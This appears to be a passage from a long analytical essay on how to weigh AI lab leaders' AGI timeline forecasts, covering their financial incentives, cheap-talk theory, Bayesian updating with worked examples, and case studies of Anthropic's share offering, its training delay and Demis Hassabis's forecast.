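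Forecasts distorted by the planning fallacy usually move the other way, getting later as the work goes on. Self-selection doesn't explain the change either, because Hassabis has been working on AGI since he co-founded DeepMind in 2010. He may have seen results that outsiders have not. But the heads of AI companies also hear one another's forecasts and react to the same public breakthroughs, so when several of them switch to earlier dates in the same year, their changes are not independent evidence.

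## What insiders gain and lose by saying that AGI is near

Insiders can honestly predict AGI too early, but the heads of AI companies also have money, staff and political influence at stake when they speak. Some of these interests favour early dates and others favour late or vague ones, so a forecaster can't tell which way a prediction is wrong just from knowing that the speaker has an interest.

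### Pressures towards early dates

Money is the clearest pressure to say that AGI is near. Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 in an $81 billion offering, and Fortune reported that the price then jumped 30 percent, valuing the company at $2 trillion. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic had talked of a potential market of $30 trillion while preparing the offering. That is about a quarter of the world's annual output, and it makes sense only if AI takes over a large part of human work. After a close reading of the prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concluded that the company's core business plan is recursive self-improvement. An investor who thought this was decades away would pay less for the shares. None of this shows that anyone at Anthropic changed a predicted date for AGI to please investors.

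In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of its responsible practices, and that these sometimes attract customers too. He doesn't mention AGI dates. Predicting that AGI is near may also help with hiring, but there is little evidence that it does, and even less that it attracts customers, who mostly pay for what a model can do now.

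Predicting that AGI will arrive soon helps insiders argue for policy, because it makes their requests urgent. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei contrasts slow political institutions with AI's "lightning pace", an argument he could not make if he expected slow progress.

### Pressures towards late or vague dates

A government has more reason to restrict or take over a company if it believes the company is about to build AGI. According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic's prospectus includes possible nationalisation among the political risks to its business.

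Alarming forecasts also make a company unpopular. In May 2026, Altman said that people had accused him of fearmongering over his warnings about jobs.

A forecast can also create legal liability. American law protects many company forecasts from investors' lawsuits, but not those made in an initial public offering. A chief executive can speculate about AGI on a podcast at little risk, but investors could sue over the same claim in a prospectus.

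Contracts can give a company a financial reason to want AGI declared early or late. Under the terms that OpenAI and Microsoft announced in October 2025, OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until an independent panel of experts verified that OpenAI had reached AGI. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early declaration and Microsoft from a late one, though OpenAI could not end the payments just by declaring AGI itself.

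### How much a free statement can convey

Cheap talk is a statement that the speaker can make without giving anything up, whether it is true or false. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel found that the more the speaker's interests differ from the listener's, the less information cheap talk can convey.

Suppose AGI is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 20 years, and the head of a laboratory knows exactly when. Investors want to know the true date, but she wants them to expect AGI two years earlier. If they believed whatever she said, she would give a date two years too early. If they added two years to correct for this, she would give a date four years too early. Because any such correction would lead her to exaggerate more, she can't credibly tell them the exact date, even though everyone knows how biased she is.

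Investors can believe an insider who makes only a rough statement about when AGI will arrive. Suppose she says either "within 14 years" or "later than that". Investors who hear the first will expect AGI in seven years on average, and those who hear the second will expect it in 17. If AGI is 14 years away, she wants them to think it is 12 years away, which is five years from either estimate. If AGI is coming sooner, the first statement suits her better, and if it is coming later, the second does, so she has no reason to lie.

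The table gives the most detailed statements that investors could believe in this example.

| How much earlier she wants investors to expect AGI | What she can credibly tell them |
|---|---|
| No earlier | The exact date |
| Half a year | 0–8, 8–14, 14–18 or 18–20 years |
| Two years | 0–14 or 14–20 years |
| Five years or more | Nothing |

The range of dates nearest the present is always the widest, so a speaker who benefits from early dates conveys the least information by saying that AGI is close. If the speaker's bias is two years, "AGI is near" rules out only the last six of the 20 years.

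Real insiders are somewhat more believable than those in this model. They speak repeatedly, so they have a reputation to protect. They also speak to investors and regulators at once, and a date early enough to excite investors may alarm regulators.

A costly signal is an act that people would expect to lose by unless they believed what it implies. Even a billion-dollar purchase is no evidence that the buyer believes AGI is near if the purchase would pay off whether or not it is.

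### Spending on computing power

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The company had $131 billion on hand, and its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal

800 ÷ (4 × 16.8) ≈ 12 years of revenue

Someone who expected demand for AI to level off would be risking ruin by signing for that much.

However, a company can sometimes back out of a spending commitment. The investment site inter.capital describes a contract under which Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, or up to $45 billion in total. Either side can leave with 90 days' notice, so Anthropic is committed to only about $3.75 billion at any time, 8 percent of the total. Suppliers also share some of the risk. Amazon agreed to invest up to $25 billion more in Anthropic, which promised to spend more than $100 billion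 on Amazon's cloud services over ten years.

A manager who expected AI to become a hugely profitable office tool, but never AGI, could sensibly sign the same contracts. The spending is therefore good evidence that Anthropic expects demand to keep growing fast, but only weak evidence that it expects AGI soon.

### Prospectuses and private emails

In its prospectus, Anthropic warned investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The risk section runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The State of AI, a news site, argues that the prospectus warning deserves more attention than the company's earlier ones. Talking about existential risk had few downsides for Anthropic and helped its brand, it says, whereas a prospectus carries legal liability.

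But companies face that liability mostly for leaving risks out. Shareholders could sue if a risk that Anthropic had omitted came true, but nobody would sue over a listed disaster that never happened. So even a company that thought AGI was a fantasy would lose little by including the warning.

Optimistic statements in a prospectus are more informative, because investors can sue over them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic claimed that it would lose to its rivals if it did not achieve recursive self-improvement. Writing that without believing the goal was achievable would be legally risky, though the claim includes no date.

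Anthropic also sounded calmer in the prospectus than its chief executive does elsewhere, although the document was still alarming for a prospectus. Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10 to 25 percent, Nolan reports. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic mentioned existential risk only briefly in the prospectus and played down the danger "quite a lot". OpenAI submitted a confidential draft prospectus in June 2026, as Wehner (2026) reported in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. If a version becomes public, readers could compare it with Altman's interviews in the same way.

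Private messages can show what insiders tell one another. Many early OpenAI emails became public after Musk, a co-founder, sued the company. In 2017, Ilya Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that within three years, robotics should be completely solved and AI should have proved a long-standing unproven theorem. If the geometry result of 2026 counts as such a theorem, the slip factor is about 3. So at least one leading insider was as over-optimistic in private as others were in public, as we would expect from the planning fallacy and self-selection. The email isn't perfect evidence of Sutskever's sincerity, because Musk was then OpenAI's main donor.

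Musk's December 2018 email is better in that respect, since he had left OpenAI's board and was not raising money for it. He wrote that competing with Google would take "billions per year immediately or forget it". Someone who thought the field needed a new idea would have had no reason to name a sum. The email suggests Musk believed in scale before OpenAI had much to sell, but it gives no date for AGI.

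### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). He called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He said that no security incident had prompted it, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

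Someone at Anthropic who thought dangerous AI was decades away would think the delay gave up six weeks of lead for very little gain in safety. If the lead were three months, that would be almost half of it. Anthropic had also gone further than it had promised investors. A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that the company would not slow down alone.

The actual loss may be much smaller. Anthropic did not stop its other research, and in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thought was slightly too low. Anthropic also said it would try waiting 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve later ones. Lifland expected this to matter more, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if Anthropic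 kept it up.

The company's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading that day, according to *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). One morning's trading is weak evidence, but if the delay raised the share price, it was not much of a sacrifice for the company.

Outsiders can't easily check the delay either. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, wondered whether Anthropic had finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause.

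The six-week delay, if genuine, is modest evidence that Amodei takes the risks of the next few models seriously, but weaker evidence of when he expects AGI. An insider who expected AGI very soon and cared only about winning would have been the least willing to wait, because six weeks matter most to someone who thinks the race is nearly over.

### The employees' letter

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*). The signatories included Amodei, chief scientists and company co-founders, according to The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026).

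At first sight, the signatories had a lot to lose. Fortune reported that the stock listing would make the average Anthropic employee worth over $40 million, and a slowdown could reduce that. But one letter is unlikely to cause a slowdown. Suppose this one raised the chance by one in a thousand, and a slowdown would cut the value of the shares by 20 percent. The expected cost to an average employee would be

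$40 million × 0.2 × 0.001 = $8,000

That is the cost of the whole letter, which would come to about $7 for each of the 1,100 signatures. Signing was also unlikely to harm anyone's career at Anthropic, since the chief executive had signed too.

Someone who didn't think AGI was near could therefore have signed the letter at little risk to themselves. The letter still shows that concern about automated AI research extends beyond a few executives. Some signatories went further. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, compared the coming acceleration to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction", as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported. But people who did not sign may have disagreed or stayed silent, so the letter can't show what share of employees agree with him.

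### Do calls for regulation serve the leading companies?

Critics think self-interest explains these appeals. Testing, audits and outside evaluators cost roughly the same for a small company as for a large one, so rules that require them favour companies that are already rich. A limit on how fast companies may advance could also protect the leader. Karpf pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slowdown in September. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he added that Amodei was very concerned, but "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO".

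Others doubted that the appeals were sincere. In June 2026, when Anthropic proposed a global mechanism for slowing AI, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he thought Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei accepts that his company's advocacy attracts accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture, in which an industry bends the rules to its own advantage.

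The details of his proposals fit the capture theory only partly. He wants the government to be able to block new models, including Anthropic's. He also wants companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. That rule would hold back the leader most, because it has the strongest model to put to work. But Anthropic itself has accepted a wait of only 14 days, a fraction of the delay he recommends for everyone.

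Some critics say that the companies could just stop, but each may want all of them to slow down and still refuse to do so alone, which Axios described as a prisoner's dilemma. Continuing to race while asking for rules is therefore equally consistent with sincere concern and with wanting rules that hurt rivals. Verifiable commitments would better distinguish these motives. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that companies needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of occasional decisions to slow down.

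The capture theory weakens calls for regulation as evidence that AGI is near, because a company could profit from the rules without believing this. But the theory is not evidence that AGI is far away.

### The change on job losses

In May 2026, Altman and Amodei both sounded less worried about AI's effect on jobs than they had a year earlier. *Sam Altman and Dario Amodei are both walking back their AI jobs* (Rogelberg, 2026) linked this change to their companies' plans to sell shares. The timing suggests a connection. Amodei spoke on 5 May and Altman on 26 May. Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft prospectus on 1 June, and OpenAI announced its own a week later.

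In an interview with Matt Comyn, the head of the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, Altman said he had been "pretty wrong" about AI's economic effects and had expected more entry-level office jobs to have disappeared "by now". He added that the risk was real when he warned of it and that the job losses "still may" happen.

Amodei changed his position less than Rogelberg's headline implies. He had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within years. He later said at an event for the financial industry that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, the 10 percent that people still do expands to fill their time and makes them about ten times as productive. But Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, reports that he immediately added that AI was moving faster than earlier technologies, so a "big disruption" was possible. Amodei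 didn't say that his earlier forecast was wrong, and its deadline had not passed.

Ordinary learning explains Altman's change of view well. Fortune reported that the Yale Budget Lab, a research centre, found no significant change in the mix of occupations or the length of unemployment among people in jobs highly exposed to AI between ChatGPT's release and March 2026. Less reassuringly, technology companies had already cut more than 115,000 jobs in 2026, compared with 124,000 in all of 2025, and some blamed AI. But someone who had expected widespread job losses by then should have changed their mind, whether or not they had shares to sell.

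The case is less clear for Amodei. Lichtenberg suggested either that Amodei had learned from new evidence or that his earlier warnings had become politically damaging while Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court. Both could be true. Incentives can affect what people emphasise without making them say anything they believe is false, and productivity is a natural thing to emphasise to bankers.

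Amodei publicly called for a slowdown in September, two months before the shares went on sale, because AI was advancing so fast. If the listing had been the main influence on him, he should have become more reassuring about AI in general. Altman said in July that AGI was very close. Both softened their message about jobs, where the data had not matched their predictions, but not about the speed of AI. This favours the explanation that they learned from the data, but it doesn't rule out the influence of the listings, because early AGI dates also appeal to investors.

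### Why a motive is not a refutation

Dismissing insiders' forecasts entirely because the speakers profit from them, as some people do, would have been a poor rule in 2025 and 2026. Altman had an obvious interest in predicting an AI research intern by September 2026, and by OpenAI's own measurements it arrived on time. Amodei had an interest in saying that AI would soon write most code, and at Anthropic it did. Todd found that superforecasters, who had no comparable stake in the companies' success, underestimated AI's progress by much more than company leaders overestimated it. Speakers with a stake can also be badly wrong, as Musk was in his robotaxi forecasts.

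In Crawford and Sobel's model, a statement conveys nothing when the speaker's interests are too far from the listener's. Such a motive justifies ignoring the statement and keeping one's earlier estimate. An investor who gave AGI by 2030 a 20 percent chance before hearing a sales pitch should still give it 20 percent afterwards. Lowering it to 5 percent because the speaker had shares to sell would treat the pitch as evidence against AGI by 2030, which makes sense only if companies are more likely to make such pitches when AGI is far away.

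A motive matters even less when listeners can check the claim themselves. OpenAI stood to gain from claiming that its model had disproved a famous conjecture in geometry, but mathematicians could read the proof.

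## How a forecaster should update on a lab's statement

Lab leaders have reasons to say that AGI is near whether or not they believe it. A forecaster can still learn from such a claim by estimating how likely the leader would be to make it if it were true, and how likely if it were false. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, uses those two estimates to update the forecast. Nobody has measured these probabilities for real lab leaders, so the numbers in the examples are illustrative.

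### Bayes' rule in odds form

The rule is simplest with odds, which are the probability that something will happen divided by the probability that it won't. A 20 percent chance corresponds to odds of 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25. In this form, the rule is

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds turns them back into a probability.

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 percent chance of arriving within three years, and the head of a lab then says, "We know how to build it." The forecaster thinks the leader would say this with probability 0.9 if AGI really is that close. If it isn't, the probability is still 0.6, because the claim helps to raise money either way. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 1.5, so the new odds and the new forecast are

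0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375

0.375 ÷ 1.375 ≈ 0.27, or 27 percent

Counting cases gives the same answer. In 100 situations like this one, AGI is near in 20, and the leader makes the claim in 18 of those. AGI is not near in the other 80, and the leader makes the claim in 48 of them. So AGI is near in 18 of the 66 cases where the forecaster hears the claim.

If the leader had declined to say so, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 0.25, and the forecast would have fallen 14 percentage points to about 6 percent. The claim raises the forecast by only seven points. When everyone expects a claim, a forecaster should update only a little on hearing it and much more if the leader declines to make it.

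The result depends heavily on how likely the leader would be to make the claim if AGI were not near. The table varies only that probability and keeps the 20 percent starting point and the 0.9.

| Chance of the claim if AGI is not near | Forecast after the claim | Forecast after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 percent | 20 percent |
| 0.6 | 27 percent | 6 percent |
| 0.3 | 43 percent | 3 percent |
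| 0.1 | 69 percent | 3 percent |

Someone who predicts AGI within a year every year, as Musk has done, belongs in the top row, and forecasters can ignore the prediction.

A lab leader's silence is informative only if the leader was free to speak. A chief executive whose lawyers have ruled out public forecasts before a share sale would stay silent whether or not the lab knew a path to AGI, so a forecaster should hardly update on that silence.

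An expensive action can be much stronger evidence than a claim. Suppose a lab would take such an action with probability 0.4 if AGI were near and 0.1 if it were not. If the lab takes it, the likelihood ratio is 4, and a forecast of 20 percent rises to 50 percent. If the lab does not, the forecast falls only to 14 percent, because the lab probably would not have acted even if AGI were near.

Few real actions are that informative. The largest technology companies were spending more than $300 billion a year on AI infrastructure by early 2026, but Sarma and colleagues give three reasons for caution about treating this as evidence. The biggest spenders are often the companies with the boldest forecasts, so the spending doesn't independently confirm what they say. A company may also spend because falling behind a rival would be disastrous, even if it doubts that AGI is close. And the richest companies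 have few other investments as attractive. If a company would spend this much with probability 0.8 when AGI is near and 0.5 when it isn't, the likelihood ratio is 1.6, about the same as for the leader's claim.

A forecaster should start from a probability that doesn't already take the lab's statement into account. Greenblatt gave some weight to what Amodei and others expected when estimating a 6 percent chance of powerful AI by early 2027, so raising that estimate because of Amodei's forecast would count the same evidence twice.

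### When five leaders agree

If five leaders say they know how to build AGI, it is tempting to apply the ratio of 1.5 five times:

0.25 × 1.5⁵ ≈ 1.9, or 66 percent

That would be correct only if, once we knew whether AGI was near, hearing one leader's statement didn't help us predict the others'. But the leaders compete for the same investors, hire one another's staff and react to the same breakthroughs. Sarma and colleagues warn that labs and forecasting communities share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors.

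A simple model allows for this. Half the time, all five leaders follow the mood of the industry, so either all of them make the claim or none does. The other half of the time, each decides independently. Each leader still makes the claim with probability 0.9 if AGI is near and 0.6 if it isn't. The probability that all five make it is

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.745 if AGI is near

0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.339 if it is not

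The likelihood ratio is now 2.2 instead of 7.6, so the forecast rises to 35 percent instead of 66. Almost half of the increase comes from the first leader, and the fifth adds less than one percentage point. If the leaders always followed the industry's mood, the other four would add nothing and the forecast would stay at 27 percent.

Disagreement is more informative than agreement in this model. If four leaders make the claim and the fifth declines to make it, the forecast falls to 24 percent, below where it stood after a single claim. So a forecaster who has heard several confident lab heads will usually learn more by looking for one who disagrees than by finding another who agrees.

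### Correcting the date

A statement such as "we know how to build AGI, and it will take two years" claims both that known methods are sufficient and that AGI will arrive by a certain date, and a forecaster needs to correct each claim separately.

A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to update on a lab leader's claim that existing methods are enough to reach AGI. If the forecaster initially gave this a 50 percent chance, and the leader's statement has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, the probability rises to 60 percent.

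For the date, the forecaster can multiply the two years by a range of slip factors. The best guide is past claims whose methods did turn out to be enough. The seven in the comparison of cases had slip factors from 0.9 to 4.0, with a median of 1.6. Projects whose builders are still trying can't appear among the successes, so the range should include something longer. One reasonable set of weights is:

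| Slip factor | Probability | Arrival if the leader said two years in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 percent | 2028 |
| 1.5 | 20 percent | 2029 |
| 2 | 20 percent | 2030 |
| 3 | 15 percent | 2032 |
| 4 | 10 percent | 2034 |
| 6 | 10 percent | 2038 |

That leaves the 40 percent chance that the methods are not enough. AGI then has to wait for a discovery. Suppose researchers have a 5 percent chance of making it each year, and engineers need two more years to use it. The chance of AGI by the end of 2032, six years away, is then

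1 − 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.19, or 19 percent

By then, 80 percent of the slip factors in the table would also have produced AGI if the methods are enough, so the overall chance is

0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.19 ≈ 0.55, or 55 percent

The same calculation for other years gives:

| By the end of | If methods are enough | If a discovery is needed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 25 percent | 0 percent | 15 percent |
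| 2029 | 45 percent | 5 percent | 29 percent |
| 2030 | 65 percent | 10 percent | 43 percent |
| 2032 | 80 percent | 19 percent | 55 percent |
| 2034 | 90 percent | 26 percent | 65 percent |
| 2038 | 100 percent | 40 percent | 76 percent |

A leader's confident "two years" has become a 15 percent chance of AGI within two years and roughly even odds within five or six. A forecaster who only added a year or two to the leader's date would miss the 24 percent chance that AGI takes more than 12 years.

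These numbers are based on one leader's date, so a forecaster with other evidence should not adopt them outright. If her own estimate for the end of 2032 is 30 percent and she weights it equally with the one based on the leader's date, she gets about 43 percent. Multiplying the stated time by a slip factor also helps only if the stated date carries some information, which it doesn't when the speaker always says "next year".

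The same model implies that a missed deadline alone is too little reason to abandon the claim that existing methods are enough, but that confidence in it should fall substantially if the delay lasts for years. If 2028 ends without AGI, the probability that the claim is true falls only from 60 to 53 percent, because delays are common even when the method works. It falls to 37 percent if AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2030, and to 17 percent if it hasn't arrived by the end of 2034.

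### What should change the weight

A claim deserves more weight when the speaker would be unlikely to make it if it were false. A defined target helps because the speaker can't later declare success on an easier version. A near date helps because a mistake will soon be public, and because an insider may already have seen the system. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that most median forecasts were close when people predicted results on published benchmarks about a year ahead. That is some reason to trust a lab's forecast of next year's test scores, but not its forecast of AGI in five years.

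Checkpoints let a forecaster update before the final date. Sarma and colleagues suggest two events that should make planners reconsider the assumption that AGI is far away: AI systems completing several-week software projects by themselves, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Suppose a leader who expects AGI in three years also names a checkpoint for next year. The forecaster thinks AI will pass it with probability 0.8 if AGI is on course and 0.3 if it isn't. Passing would raise the forecast from 27 percent to 50 percent, and failing would lower it to about 10 percent, both much larger changes than the original claim produced.

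A scored record is useful only if it includes the times the speaker did not predict a breakthrough. Suppose someone asks a leader every January whether a given kind of breakthrough will come that year. In ten years it comes twice, and she predicts it both times. If she also predicted it in two of the eight years when it did not come, her "yes" has a likelihood ratio of 1 ÷ 0.25 = 4. If she predicted it in all eight, the ratio is 1, even though she never missed a breakthrough.

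AI Forecast Ledger can't provide such a ratio because it logs the predictions people made but not the years in which they expected nothing. One of its four misses is the forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete. To judge how much weight that forecaster's next warning deserves, someone would also need to know how many other professions he had considered safe and whether he was right about them.

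When a speaker's private information later proves correct, a forecaster should give that speaker's next hint more weight. OpenAI's leaders sounded certain in January 2025 partly because training models to reason was working, and useful agents appeared by the end of the year. But a lab's unpublished results can look better than they are. Sarma and colleagues recount that OpenAI had funded the FrontierMath benchmark and had access to most of its problems and solutions. The mathematicians who contributed problems did not know this until the day OpenAI announced its o3 model's score. Meta submitted a specially tuned version of a Llama 4 model to a public leaderboard that differed substantially from the version it released. Outside evaluators often measure much lower scores than developers report, so someone other than the lab should confirm its results.

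Statements against the speaker's interest deserve extra weight for the same reason that acts that require a sacrifice do. For example, McCarthy said in 1977 that AI needed conceptual breakthroughs, even though he ran a laboratory that depended on AI grants.

### Does it matter who is speaking?

A lab leader's claim is easier to evaluate when the leader gives reasons that others can inspect. If the reasons are a published trend and an argument for why it will continue, a forecaster can judge both directly. On one view, the leader's own opinion then deserves almost no further weight, because the forecaster already has the evidence behind it. Philosophers of science call this screening off.

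Suppose the published data have already moved a forecaster to 40 percent. Given those data, a lab leader would call AGI near with probability 0.9 if it is near and 0.85 if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.06, so the leader's statement raises the forecast only to 41 percent. Treating the data and the leader's reading of them as independent evidence would again count the data twice.

The main objection to discounting a lab's statement is that insiders hold evidence they can't publish. Sarma and colleagues consider the speed at which AI accelerates AI research the most relevant indicator of rapid gains, and the best data on it are proprietary, including internal measures of productivity and records of the code that staff and AI systems write. A lab can't release all these data without helping its competitors. Someone who has seen them may have good reason to be confident even if the public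 argument looks weak.

This reply is strongest for claims about the next year or so, which may rest on systems that already exist. It is weaker for claims about 2035, because no lab has results from systems that haven't been built yet. Disagreement among insiders also weakens it. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training in the same organisation, looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will arrive. If a lab's private data settled the question, its staff would agree much more than they do.

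Who makes a claim also matters when the listener can't judge the reasons for it. An energy minister can see on a graph that pretraining loss is falling but may not know whether it will keep falling, so she has to rely on someone else's judgement. She would do better to ask an evaluator with access to the lab's data than to ask the lab's chief executive. Sarma and colleagues propose that labs share such data with regulators or independent evaluators, perhaps through a trusted consortium. Outsiders could then rely less on a speaker's reputation.

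### Heavy discount or modest delay

Forecasters disagree about how much to discount lab leaders' AGI dates. Some give the dates almost no weight, while others treat them as slightly optimistic and add a modest delay.

People who heavily discount lab leaders' claims can point to 70 years of failed predictions about thinking machines, the leaders' financial interests, and the many AI researchers who doubt that current approaches will lead to AGI. They also argue that recent successes on benchmarks and in programming are poor evidence of how AI will do at other human work. On this view, a lab leader's predicted date carries almost no information, and a forecaster should keep the estimate they had before hearing it.

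The best evidence for a modest delay is Todd's rule of reading leaders' six-month predictions as six to 18 months. The four sources of progress he identified in early 2025 (pretraining, reinforcement learning, letting models think for longer, and better agent software) have all kept working so far. Supporters can add that the old failures came from methods that did not work, whereas today's methods clearly achieve a lot.

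Most of the gap between the two groups comes from whether they think existing methods are enough, even though they seem to be arguing about delay. Suppose a leader says in December 2026 that AGI is two years away. A sceptic gives existing methods a 20 percent chance of being enough and uses the slip factors from the table above. An optimist gives them 85 percent and expects a slip factor between 1 and 3. If a discovery is still missing, both give it a 5 percent chance of being made each year.

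| Assumptions | Chance of AGI by the end of 2032 |
|---|---|
| Sceptic's | 31 percent |
| Sceptic's, with the optimist's slip factors | 35 percent |
| Sceptic's, with the optimist's view of the methods | 71 percent |
| Optimist's | 88 percent |

Persuading the sceptic that lab leaders are usually only a little late would add four percentage points, while persuading them that the methods are enough would add 40. Todd's scores are mostly about timing over short periods, so they can't settle whether the methods are enough, although they count against sceptics who had expected existing methods to stall by now.

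Some sceptics could accept a lab's date for AGI and still expect little economic change for years afterwards. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists who consider AI a "normal technology", have written that AGI is not a milestone. Sarma and colleagues cite Narayanan and Kapoor for the view that regulation, the slow reorganisation of companies and public opposition will delay AI's economic effects even if its abilities improve quickly.

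Averaging the two positions can hide what they disagree about. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) discuss why it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and the *AI 2027* scenario. Sarma and colleagues recommend comparing the models of technological change behind the forecasts instead of averaging their dates. Averaging 2029 and 2050 gives about 2040, which neither side may consider especially likely. A forecaster who is unsure which side is right should give some probability to both an early and a late arrival.

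A forecaster can reasonably add a modest delay to a lab's prediction about a defined task within a year or so, because lab leaders have a good recent record on such predictions. For predictions of AGI itself, a forecaster who has specific doubts about the methods can also reasonably apply a heavy discount.

### Hassabis's forecast of October 2026

Demis Hassabis forecasts that AGI will arrive in two to three years, which means between October 2028 and October 2029. His forecast is a good test of the method because he gives a date without claiming that existing techniques are enough.

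His target, a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind, is demanding but fairly clear. The "Einstein Test" makes part of it concrete, but it would be hard to run because someone would have to train a capable model using only what people knew in 1911. He has published no checkpoints. He also doesn't present the date as certain. In Versolexis' *Why AGI is bigger than the industrial revolution*, a transcript of an earlier interview, he says he has "a probability distribution around the timings".

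His forecast changed less than the headlines implied. In June, he said AGI was three to five years away, with an error of no more than one year, as The Paper reported. That range runs from mid-2028 to mid-2032 and includes his entire October range. Asked in the earlier interview whether AGI was closer than he had once thought, he said "Not really", but by October he was "updating nearer and nearer". The October statement therefore narrows his forecast towards the early end, which is weaker evidence of a private breakthrough than a completely new date would be.

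Part of his confidence reportedly comes from Isomorphic Labs, a company he runs that uses AI to design drugs. It planned to apply by the end of 2026 to begin its first human trial. Outsiders can check whether it does, but applying on time would mainly show that AI is useful for designing drugs. A system built to design drugs can do it very well without having most of the abilities in his definition.

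Agreement from other insiders adds little evidence. Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis and is its chief AGI scientist, also expects AGI around 2028, according to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)*. But he and Hassabis work at the same company and see many of the same results. Kanchwala notes that Amodei has given a similar range for AI that is better than almost all humans at almost all tasks, but that the definitions differ and agreement on a number doesn't prove it right.

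DeepMind also publishes work on what would follow AGI. *What comes after AGI?* (Genewein, 2026) describes four routes from AGI to superintelligence: larger models, new technological paradigms, better coordination among agents, and recursive self-improvement. A lab might sensibly commission such an essay even if it expected AGI in 15 years, so its publication is very weak evidence that AGI is near.

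Hassabis has reasons to predict AGI both early and late. An early date makes his company's work look more valuable. But he also argues against regulating AI before people understand it better, and telling governments that AGI is two years away makes it harder to persuade them to wait.

His most informative statements are about what AI still lacks. He told Kantrowitz, in *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, that continual learning "has not been cracked yet", and he has said that AGI will probably need one or two more major breakthroughs. A lab head gains little by admitting such gaps. Suppose he would do so with probability 0.3 if existing methods were enough for AGI and 0.7 if they were not. A forecaster who had given existing methods a 50 percent chance of being enough would then lower it to 30 percent.

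The date correction starts from the middle of his range, two and a half years, and uses the same slip factors as before. If a discovery is needed, a 10 percent chance each year seems fairer than 5 percent, because Hassabis has identified some of the gaps and several rich labs are working on them. Allowing two years to turn the discovery into a working system gives:

| By October | If methods are enough | If a discovery is needed | Overall |
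|---|---|---|---|
| 2029 | 25 percent | 10 percent | About 15 percent |
| 2031 | 65 percent | 27 percent | 38 percent |
| 2034 | 80 percent | 47 percent | 57 percent |
| 2036 | 90 percent | 57 percent | 67 percent |

The early numbers may be too low. Hassabis's date already allows time for the breakthroughs he expects, so if none is needed, AGI could arrive before his range begins. The largest uncertainty is how quickly researchers make discoveries, especially now that AI helps them. Raising the yearly chance of discovery from 10 to 25 percent raises the forecast for 2031 from 38 to 60 percent. Anyone debating the forecast should therefore spend more time on that yearly chance than on Hassabis's record or motives.

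Hassabis has not given a checkpoint, but assuming two years of engineering also implies one. If AGI needs another discovery, researchers would have to make it by October 2027 for AGI to arrive by October 2029. Continual learning is the gap to watch, since he has named it. If it is still unsolved at the end of 2027, his date can hold only if existing methods are enough or engineers need much less than two years.
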